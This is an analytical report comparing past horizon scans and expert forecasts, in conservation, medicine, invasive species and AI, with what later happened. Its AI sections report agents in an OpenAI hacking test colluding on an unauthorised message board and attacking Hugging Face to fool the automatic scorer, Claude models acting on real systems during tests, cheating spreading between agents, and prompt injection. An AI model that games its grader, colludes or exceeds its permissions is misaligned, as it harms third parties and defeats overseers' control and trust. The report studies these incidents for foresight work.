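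The Japanese figures also leave out timing. NISTEP, the government research institute that carried out the check, did not compare predicted and actual years because it was often hard to determine the year in which something came true. So a topic that experts expected in 1980 counts as a success even if it arrived in 1999. A nineteen-year delay would matter a lot to a ministry deciding when to train engineers or write safety rules. The check of the first survey also covered only 530 of its 644 topics, including those that experts had expected before 1991.

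Other follow-ups were less favourable. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their forecasts. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

Forecasters who don't use panels have had trouble too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technological innovations that they thought likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had judges check the list, and about 45 percent had come true. If Kahn and Wiener meant their remark as a forecast, they were badly overconfident. However, the judges found many items too ambiguous to assess easily. The 45 percent success rate could also be impressive or poor, because nobody knows how obvious each item seemed to experts in 1967.

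*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts put events too late about as often as too early, so the optimism Kreling found is not universal. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not show why.

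This suggests using an expert panel to decide which developments deserve preparation, and trends in cost or performance to estimate when they will happen. It also suggests recording the two judgements separately, because a panel that predicts a development by 2035 may be right that it will happen but wrong by a decade about when.

### Medical breakthroughs and the ones a panel missed

In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) counted an expert panel's misses, which very few evaluators have done. They had convened the experts in 2001, at the request of the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, to forecast medical breakthroughs. After a review of the literature on each candidate breakthrough, the experts met for a day and voted on how likely each one was to be in widespread use within 20 years. In 2017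 and 2018, panels that included some of the original experts graded the forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease.

The graders rated 15 of the 17 forecasts "close to correct" or "directionally correct", and the other two wrong. They also named three breakthroughs that the 2001 experts had not predicted: brain scans that show the protein deposits of Alzheimer's, replacement heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, and implanted devices that make a failing heart beat in step.

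The result of 15 out of 17 overstates how accurate the forecasts were. The experts had given five advances against Alzheimer's a 30 or 40 percent chance each, and none was on course to succeed by 2021. The graders still rated four of these forecasts close to correct and the other directionally correct. Their instructions were to give full credit when an unlikely breakthrough had not happened, as long as scientists were still working on it. Under that rule, a forecast of 5 percent earns the same grade as one of 40 percent, but their Brier scores are 0.005 and 0.32, where 0 is perfect.

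The experts may have been unlucky. If their percentages were right and the five advances were independent, there was about an 11 percent chance that all five would fail. Five forecasts are too few to show whether a panel is calibrated.

Their record on heart disease is easier to judge. The experts gave five innovations at least an even chance, and three of those predictions proved at least partly right. They were certain that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual examination of the heart's arteries, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. Some hospitals did switch to scans, but of another kind. The experts also gave slim chances to two treatments that many doctors were enthusiastic about in 2001, and neither caught on. Those correct doubts could have been as useful to a funder as a correct prediction of success.

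The count of three misses depended on a voting rule. The heart panel considered 11 possible omissions and required a two-thirds majority to call one a miss. Only two reached that majority, and stents that release drugs to keep an artery open were among those that came close. With a lower threshold, the organisers might well have reported more misses.

### The bioengineering issues of 2017

The 2017 bioengineering scan had some striking successes within three years, according to Kemp and colleagues. One of its issues was editing human embryos in ways that future generations would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. Kemp and colleagues date the announcement to late 2019, but that was when a Chinese court sentenced him to prison.

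Another issue was "platform" technology for pandemics, which lets developers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease. By May 2020, many of the candidate vaccines against Covid-19 came from earlier work on influenza, SARS or Ebola. A third issue was better photosynthesis. In 2018, researchers reported that engineered plants had produced about 20 percent more biomass in the field. Military funding of bioengineering also remained substantial. The US defence research agency, for instance, was paying for work on skin that repels mosquitoes.

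These four successes are not equally impressive. A prediction that military funding will matter is likely to come true if the military is already funding the work. Chinese researchers had reported editing human embryos in 2015, so gene editing was already a known danger by 2017. Platform vaccines look like the best pick, since few people outside the field had reason to care about them until 2020.

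Kemp and colleagues, some of whom had also run the 2017 scan, mention these four issues as examples and don't score the full list of 20. Readers therefore can't tell whether the other 16 failed, were slow to develop, or succeeded but were left out for lack of space.

### Lists of invasive species

Horizon scanners in several countries rank foreign animals and plants by how likely they are to arrive and do damage. One British exercise ranked the quagga mussel first, and the mussel turned up in the UK five months after the ranking was published. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, accepts this as a successful identification but argues that such lists are not horizon scans.

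In Hulme's view, a horizon scan looks for changes that people barely recognise yet, such as a new trade route or technology that could carry species to new places. Ranked lists are mostly based on databases of species that have already invaded somewhere else. Hulme calls this approach environmental scanning, a search of existing information for threats that may arrive within about five years.

The quagga mussel was already known to be dangerous, and the compilers judged that it would probably reach Britain next. That was useful, since British port officials may never have heard of the mussel and the list could have given them a real early warning. But predicting the arrival of a known invader is much easier than noticing a threat that nobody has recorded, so the mussel's arrival doesn't show that the compilers could do the latter.

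Lists of known invaders also leave out species that have not yet invaded anywhere. Hulme reports that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves in another region. A compiler who relied entirely on such records would have missed all of these species, but not necessarily half of the damage, because many of them probably did little harm.

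Even a correct warning can come too late. Experts rated the red imported fire ant a high risk to Europe, but the ant was already established in Sicily by the time they published their assessment. An automated service run by the European Food Safety Authority monitors more than 12,000 sources in 72 languages. It first reported the established ants in 2023, after the media had, and far too late for an effective eradication campaign.

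Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, that scanners often claim success when a species on their list is later found, even though this doesn't show that anyone prevented harm. The quagga mussel, for example, was already in British water when people found it. To show that the list had helped, its compilers would need evidence that officials responded faster, or kept the mussel out of more rivers, than they would have without it.

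A list can also seem more accurate than it is because it affects where people search. Suppose 20 listed and 20 unlisted species enter a country. Inspectors look for the listed ones and find 15, but notice only five of the others. The compilers could then report that 75 percent of the new arrivals had been on their list, when the true figure was 50 percent. It is sensible to look hardest for the species most likely to cause harm, but what inspectors find that way is not an independent test of the list.

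Haubrock and colleagues want evaluators to compare results with a "no-scan baseline", an estimate of what would have happened without the exercise. They accept that this is hard because few places have monitored invasions for long enough. A government could make it easier by introducing a list in some regions a few years before others and measuring how long each region takes to detect and remove new species.

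### Misses that nobody counts

Evaluators start with a published list of issues and check what happened to them, as in the ten-year conservation review, the Japanese surveys and the follow-up to the bioengineering scan. None of these counts important developments that the experts failed to mention, so none can be used to calculate sensitivity, the share of important developments that the experts identified.

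Individual examples show that scans can miss major developments. Hulme points out that an earlier scan of the future of biological invasions listed 14 issues for the next 20 years but included neither a global pandemic nor the rise of AI as a challenge to the field. It did include military conflict, though not in Europe. The pandemic was relevant to invasion biology because Covid-19 changed trade and travel, which are among the main ways that species move around the world.

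Accounts of scanning also tend to leave out failed systems, which makes automated warning look much more effective than it is. The oyster herpes warning is a favourite example of what scanning can achieve, yet Hulme reports that the system behind it, the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, has since become obsolete because it cost a lot and rarely succeeded. An American programme called PREDICT spent a decade trying to give early warning of viruses that jump from animals to people. By Hulme's account, it did not succeed, and it closed a few months before Covid-19 emerged.

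Most forecasts have had no follow-up. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues collected 685 medical technologies that 15 studies had predicted between 1986 and 2010. They sorted the predictions by type and purpose, but noted that researchers still had to test their accuracy. Half of the predictions with a known date looked ten years ahead or less, so those had all come due by 2020.

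To count misses fairly, an evaluator could ask people who have not seen the original list to name the ten most important developments of the past decade, then check how many the list included. Shekelle and Goldman came close to this, although some of their graders had helped to make the forecasts. The organisers should choose the graders and the rules before the results are known. Otherwise, they will be tempted to rule an embarrassing omission outside the scan's scope.

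Evaluators would also have to decide how closely an issue must match what happened to count as a hit. Seymour and colleagues included the spread of animal diseases to people in their 2020 scan for South Africa, just before Covid-19. They considered how conservation could help prevent such diseases, but did not foresee that lockdowns would stop wildlife tourism. The country's tourism industry lost more than 40 percent of its jobs. An evaluator who looked only at the issue's title would record a hit, although a game reserve manager who had read the scan in January 2020 would still have been unprepared for the loss of visitors.

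Vague wording makes this problem worse. Something that fits "zoonotic disease", "military funding" or "new uses of genetic data" will happen somewhere every year, so organisers who published only such headings could claim a nearly perfect record without having told anyone what to do. Organisers can prevent this by adding a sentence to each issue that says what they would expect to see in five or ten years if it were becoming important, and what would show that it wasn't. For zoonotic disease, a sign of growing importance might be a new animal virus that leads several countries to restrict travel.

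### Warnings that people act on

A correct warning can look wrong if people act on it and prevent the harm. Australia began decontaminating used aquaculture equipment after the oyster herpes warning. If the virus never arrives on second-hand equipment, a later evaluator may record the warning as a false alarm. Gordon and Helmer listed self-defeating prophecies among the possible objections to their Delphi study in 1964.

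The British health test may contain several such cases. Simpson and colleagues point out that the main purpose of an early-warning system is to help control how new technologies spread, so a good warning may reduce the impact that the experts later judge. If five of the 31 false alarms in the reconstructed counts were technologies whose large impact the health service prevented, the centre would have caught ten of 12 important technologies, and 28 percent of its alarms would have been real, twice the measured share.

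Publishing a forecast can also improve the forecasters' record. Ministries and companies may invest in a technology because a government survey listed it as likely, so some of Japan's topics may have been realised partly because they were on the list. Publishing an issue can also attract researchers and journalists, whose articles an evaluator later counts. This effect was probably small for microplastics, which had plenty of other publicity, but it could be large for an obscure issue with few papers.

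Warnings are hard to evaluate because people may act on them and prevent the predicted outcome. This can also become an excuse for any failed alarm if nobody checks what was done in response. The explanation holds only if somebody received the warning and acted in time, in a way that could plausibly have changed the outcome. It doesn't explain why the moon base that Japanese experts expected in the 2010s never appeared, since nobody acted on the forecast to prevent it.

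Organisers could settle many of these cases by recording who acted on each warning, when, and at what cost. They could also compare places that acted with places that didn't. If oyster herpes reached several countries that let in used equipment untreated, but not those that cleaned it, Australia's precaution would look like a success. If it also stayed out of the countries that didn't clean the equipment, the equipment was probably never much of a danger.

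## How scans and forecasts of AI compare with what happened

Several open lists of AI risks are now old enough to check. The experts who compiled them did well at identifying crimes that people would commit with AI, but badly at identifying what AI systems would do on their own. Forecasters mostly expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did.

### Four open lists

In February 2017, 36 people from universities, AI companies and policy organisations met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. They heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then worked through scenarios in small groups. Some stayed for a second day and voted on which defences to pursue, but nobody scored the threats.

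In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew on these discussions and their own research to list 19 threats. They considered only technology that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years. They warned of scam emails that software tailors to each victim, imitated voices, fake videos of politicians, and rivals who copy a company's model by sending it questions and studying the answers. In one of their short stories, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry.

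University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and crime in February 2019 and published the results in 2020. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, ten from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The organisers had already collected possible crimes from research, news and fiction, and delegates could add others.

Six groups rated each crime for the harm it would do, the criminal's gain, how easy it would be to commit, and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers added the first two ratings together and the last two together, then ranked each crime by the lower total. A very harmful crime that hardly anyone could commit would therefore rank low. Fake audio and video ranked highest. The rest of the top six were driverless cars as weapons, tailored scam messages, attacks on AI-controlled systems, mass blackmail and fake news. Forged art and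 music ranked last.

The ten priority risks in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) came from existing research and a standing group of experts on AI futures. According to the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, they are:

- sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between developers
- AI systems with misaligned objectives
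- concentrated power
- failures in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that can't keep up
- opaque systems
- worsening inequality

Most of these headings are as broad as "regulation of bioengineering", the kind of topic that the organisers of the bioengineering scans tried to keep off their lists. The OECD also describes all ten as present today, so its list summarises known worries more than it identifies new ones.

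Only the scan of AI in universities followed the full horizon-scanning procedure. In *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, Beard, Roehrick and colleagues used the IDEA protocol with 27 researchers, university leaders and company staff from Britain and the United States. Twenty-one of the participants submitted two to five issues each, for a total of 72. Participants each rated ten issues for likelihood, timing and novelty, and at least two people other than the proposer looked into each issue.

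In September 2025 the group held two online workshops, one on broad themes and the other on the most speculative issues, possible duplicates, and the issues on which ratings differed most. Discussing divisive issues is a sensible safeguard against averaging the ratings.

The organisers then cut the list to 40 issues for a final scoring. They removed nine more after the first 11 people responded, to save the others work, so those 11 had more influence than the rest. The published list has 14 issues. Seven may emerge within five years, such as students learning from AI-generated "shadow curricula" that no teacher has seen. The other seven may emerge later, and include universities without campuses and AI companions that become students' main teachers.

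### Checking the lists against events

The table compares three of the lists with nine developments. "Specific" means someone who read the list beforehand could have known what to guard against. "Vague" means the event fits under a broader heading. "Later list" means the event happened before the list was published, so the list gets no credit for including it.

| Date | Event | Brundage and colleagues | London workshop, 2019 | OECD |
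|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Criminals imitate an executive's voice and obtain €220,000 from a British energy firm | Specific | Specific | Later list |
| 2022–23 | People override language models' instructions through prompt injection | Vague | Vague | Later list |
| January 2025 | OpenAI accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' answers | Specific | Absent | Absent |
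| August 2025 | Parents sue OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for their teenage son's death | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that state-backed hackers used its Claude model to run most of a spying campaign | Specific | Specific | Vague |
| January 2026 | Britain's media regulator investigates X after users of its Grok chatbot make sexualised images of real people | Absent | Vague | Vague |
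| July 2026 | AI agents in an OpenAI test coordinate without permission and attack another company | Absent | Absent | Vague |
| September–October 2026 | Anthropic discloses that Claude models acted on real systems and websites during tests | Absent | Absent | Vague |
| November 2026 | Experiments show that cheating spreads between AI agents | Absent | Absent | Absent |

These are well-known developments picked with hindsight, so the table can show what kinds of events the lists included, but not how often the lists were right. Another grader might grade a few cells differently.

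Every "specific" entry involves people using AI to do something that attackers or competitors already did by other means. Brundage and colleagues could cite companies already selling voice imitation and an experiment in which software wrote personalised scam messages on Twitter. They were extrapolating from these demonstrations, which was still useful because few bank staff in early 2018 would have thought to doubt a familiar voice on the telephone.

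The London delegates were even more precise about one fraud, in which they imagined criminals impersonating people's children in video calls to elderly parents. By March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was warning the public about callers who used cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble.

Neither list gave sexual deepfakes an entry of their own, which was a much worse omission. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017, before either list appeared. The London scoring method probably made the omission more likely. Delegates rated AI-assisted stalking low for harm because each case hurts one person and they saw little scope for doing it at scale, but a cheap tool can be used to hurt many people one at a time.

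The lists also contained threats that have largely not materialised. No terrorist attack by a bomb-carrying cleaning robot became public in the five years that Brundage and colleagues considered. They said their scenarios were not forecasts, so this is not a failed prediction, but a police force that had prepared for all 19 threats would have wasted some of its money. The London delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, so the driverless-car attacks they listed could still occur by 2034.

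Some forecasts of threats are hard to grade. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that investigators often can't tell whether AI, ordinary software or a person wrote a scam message. A threat may therefore have arrived years before anyone could prove it.

It is too early to judge the university scan, but several of its near-term issues had already begun. For example, Beard and colleagues cite studies of students who rely on AI to think for them, which university staff already knew about in 2025. Nobody in the group disputed that AI was already transforming higher education. The organisers noticed this unusual agreement and attributed it partly to who volunteers for such a project. A panel of such volunteers is unlikely to warn universities that they are spending too much on AI.

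### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were taking a hacking test, each in its own closed-off environment. One concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. Others found the board and worked together on ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

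About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

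Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. In September it published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises other unintended actions that Anthropic described in October. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website.

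In November, Sumer Vaid reported experiments in which agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. They also carried the habit over to new tasks.

Researchers had described most of the ingredients years before. Brundage and colleagues cited a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others about flaws in the goals people give AI systems. Amodei attended the Oxford workshop, as did several other specialists in the problem. The list omits the subject because the organisers restricted the list to deliberate misuse. They also excluded competitive races between developers, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

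Later work came closer to what happened, though it appeared after OpenAI's o1 model had worked around a broken test in 2024. In February 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a long study of the risks from many interacting AI agents, including collusion and errors that spread through a network. By late 2025, the closed list that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel had a heading for multi-agent risks. On this danger, that list, which was compiled from existing literature, did better than the open lists, whose organisers had mostly asked about something else.

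The three lists therefore omitted agents mainly because scanners did not collect the evidence that was available. In 2024, the OECD's experts had access to both the 2016 paper and the o1 episode. By the spring of 2025, a scanner who combined that episode with the research on collusion could have usefully listed the risk that agents sharing any part of a computer network would help each other cheat on a test. Adding that they might break into another company to do it would have been a guess, though a reasonable one.

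Foresight also fell short on details and timing. One of the investigators, a specialist in AI risk, wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader wrote that people had long predicted ruthless, deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals. The reader had not foreseen, however, that agents would recruit other agents whose budgets were nearly used up, or that this would happen in 2026.

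Such details matter for preventing incidents. The OECD's entry illustrates "misaligned objectives" with software that learns to discriminate between job applicants, and it also mentions more autonomous systems and possible catastrophe. But it would have given an official no particular reason to ask whether agents in separate tests could leave each other messages.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to grade than lists of risks, because many give a number and a date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025, so the forecasts included some of Todd's own.

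| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
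| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most other people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

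The mathematics forecast was off by almost three decades. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 1.73, close to the worst possible score of 2. One bad score is weak evidence of a shared mistake, but a table of errors in the same direction suggests one.

Todd identifies two mistakes in the forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated test scores as if they rose in equal steps. Doubling a score from 2 percent to 4 looks trivial, but the same rate of progress can later take a model from 10 percent to 20. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since.

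Not every forecast was too slow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised this to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, but they concluded that their forecast was too fast. The scenario nevertheless underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

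AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the optimists look much less accurate. It tracks 12 bold public predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only one of those five had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the boldest claims, which are more likely to be wrong than a panel's median.

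The two records are compatible because they mostly cover different things. AI did better than expected on tests, but several predictions about how quickly it would replace people were too bold. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure early, but according to AI Forecast Ledger, a news report in October 2026 put OpenAI's revenue $20 billion below earlier projections.

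Longer-range forecasts remain cautious. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. It is too early to check these forecasts, and people who underestimated AI's test scores may still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

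Underestimating progress can also lead experts to underestimate risk. In the institute's survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and an expert considers rapid progress 20 percent likely. The overall risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.26 percent. If the results in the table persuade the expert to raise that 20 percent to 50, the risk roughly doubles to 0.54 percent, although the expert has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability.

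### How quickly a panel's answers go out of date

The Government Office for Science quotes METR's estimate that the length of software tasks leading models complete about half the time grew from four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months.

During the nine months a panel might take from its first questionnaire to publication, the length of task that AI models can handle doubles about three times. Members of a panel that started in May 2025 would have judged models that could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. Readers would have received the results in February 2026, when models could handle tasks equal to a day and a half of office work.

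Real exercises have often been slower. Brundage and colleagues published a year after their workshop, and the London organisers took about 18 months. Britain's first AI scenarios were published 15 months after they were finished, long enough for almost five doublings at the average rate.

The comparison is limited because it depends on two points, covers only software tasks and allows failure half the time. The Government Office for Science warns that the measure does not imply that AI can work as independently in real jobs. Panel findings also go out of date at different speeds. A panel's view of what agents can do on their own may be obsolete within months, but its view of how universities approve new courses will probably last for years because universities change slowly.

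Organisers could print the date of each judgement, name the models that panellists had in mind, and ask them to answer the questions most likely to date again just before publication. They could also release urgent issues as soon as the scoring ends. For example, an issue about agents that communicate between tests would have been far more useful to the people running those tests in June 2026 than in a report the following spring.

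Software may help with questions that someone has already written. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. A scan's organisers could therefore update some probabilities every day. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters do on less common questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A daily forecast wouldn't have helped with the message board unless someone had thought to ask about it.

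### Whether the older record applies to AI

Conservation scanners identified microplastics as an issue about six years before the public noticed. It is hard to imagine an AI panel getting that much notice of anything specific. Prompt injection went from a public demonstration to the top of a security organisation's list in under a year, so an annual scan would have had one chance to catch it, perhaps none. Scanning has produced good results in conservation and medicine partly because the issues there developed slowly enough for scanners to find them in time.

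Secrecy makes the comparison less reliable. A biologist can sample almost any river, but only OpenAI's staff could see what its agents were doing. OpenAI later said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026. Outsiders first heard about the boards in August, when the company gave a presentation at a security conference.

Even the investigators had restricted access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and nearly all their data came from a single week. They could not query the main model involved, and some readers complained that OpenAI had set the terms. By contrast, people who scan for new drugs can use trial records and applications to regulators to see roughly which ones are coming.

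Panels on AI risk also have few precedents to draw on. When British experts ranked the quagga mussel first among likely invaders, they knew what it had done in other countries. Before 2026 nobody had a record of hundreds of AI agents organising themselves to attack a company. Panellists had to reason from theory and laboratory results, which made it much harder to estimate how often such attacks would happen.

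In other ways AI is easier to monitor than river sediment, which very few people ever examine for plastic. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and any of them might notice odd behaviour and post it online. The public learned of prompt injection in roughly this way.

Researchers can also test AI systems directly, whereas nobody can release an invasive mussel into a hundred identical lakes. Vaid ran thousands of agents through controlled experiments and published within four months of the July incident. A panel that disagrees about whether agents will copy each other's cheating can ask for an experiment, which would settle more than another round of scoring.

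Feedback on AI forecasts also comes quickly. The evaluators of Britain's medical scanning centre waited three to five years to learn which technologies had mattered, and the conservation scanners waited ten. Todd could grade dozens of forecasts after 18 months, and took less time than that to find and correct two systematic errors. Within a year or two, an AI panel that publishes checkable forecasts should be able to learn which of its members deserve more weight.

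These advantages mostly apply to released models and common events. Outsiders have a good chance of finding a weakness early in a product that millions of people use, perhaps better than a conservation panel's chance of finding a new pollutant. But when a weakness first appears in a model that only one company can run, outsiders may have no way to learn of it until the company discloses it. The company's own scanners could find it, but they would need access to the test records and permission to look for problems that nobody had reported.

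Forecasters also get the least quick feedback on the questions with the highest stakes. A forecaster who misjudges how well AI will do on a mathematics test finds out within months and can adjust, but a year without a catastrophe gives little evidence on whether an estimate of 1 percent was better than one of 0.01 percent. Accurate forecasts about mathematics tests are some evidence of good judgement, but they don't show which of those two estimates is better.

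Accuracy figures from slower fields therefore apply poorly to AI. The British health centre's 71 percent sensitivity depended on regulated products and a fairly complete list of candidates, neither of which exists for AI. The causes of error in those fields are a much better guide. The Oxford organisers missed misbehaving agents because of how they defined their subject, just as the WHO's experts rarely mentioned dangers outside health. That kind of mistake doesn't depend on how fast the technology moves. Organisers can reduce it if, before anyone submits an issue, they ask a few outsiders what the question leaves out.
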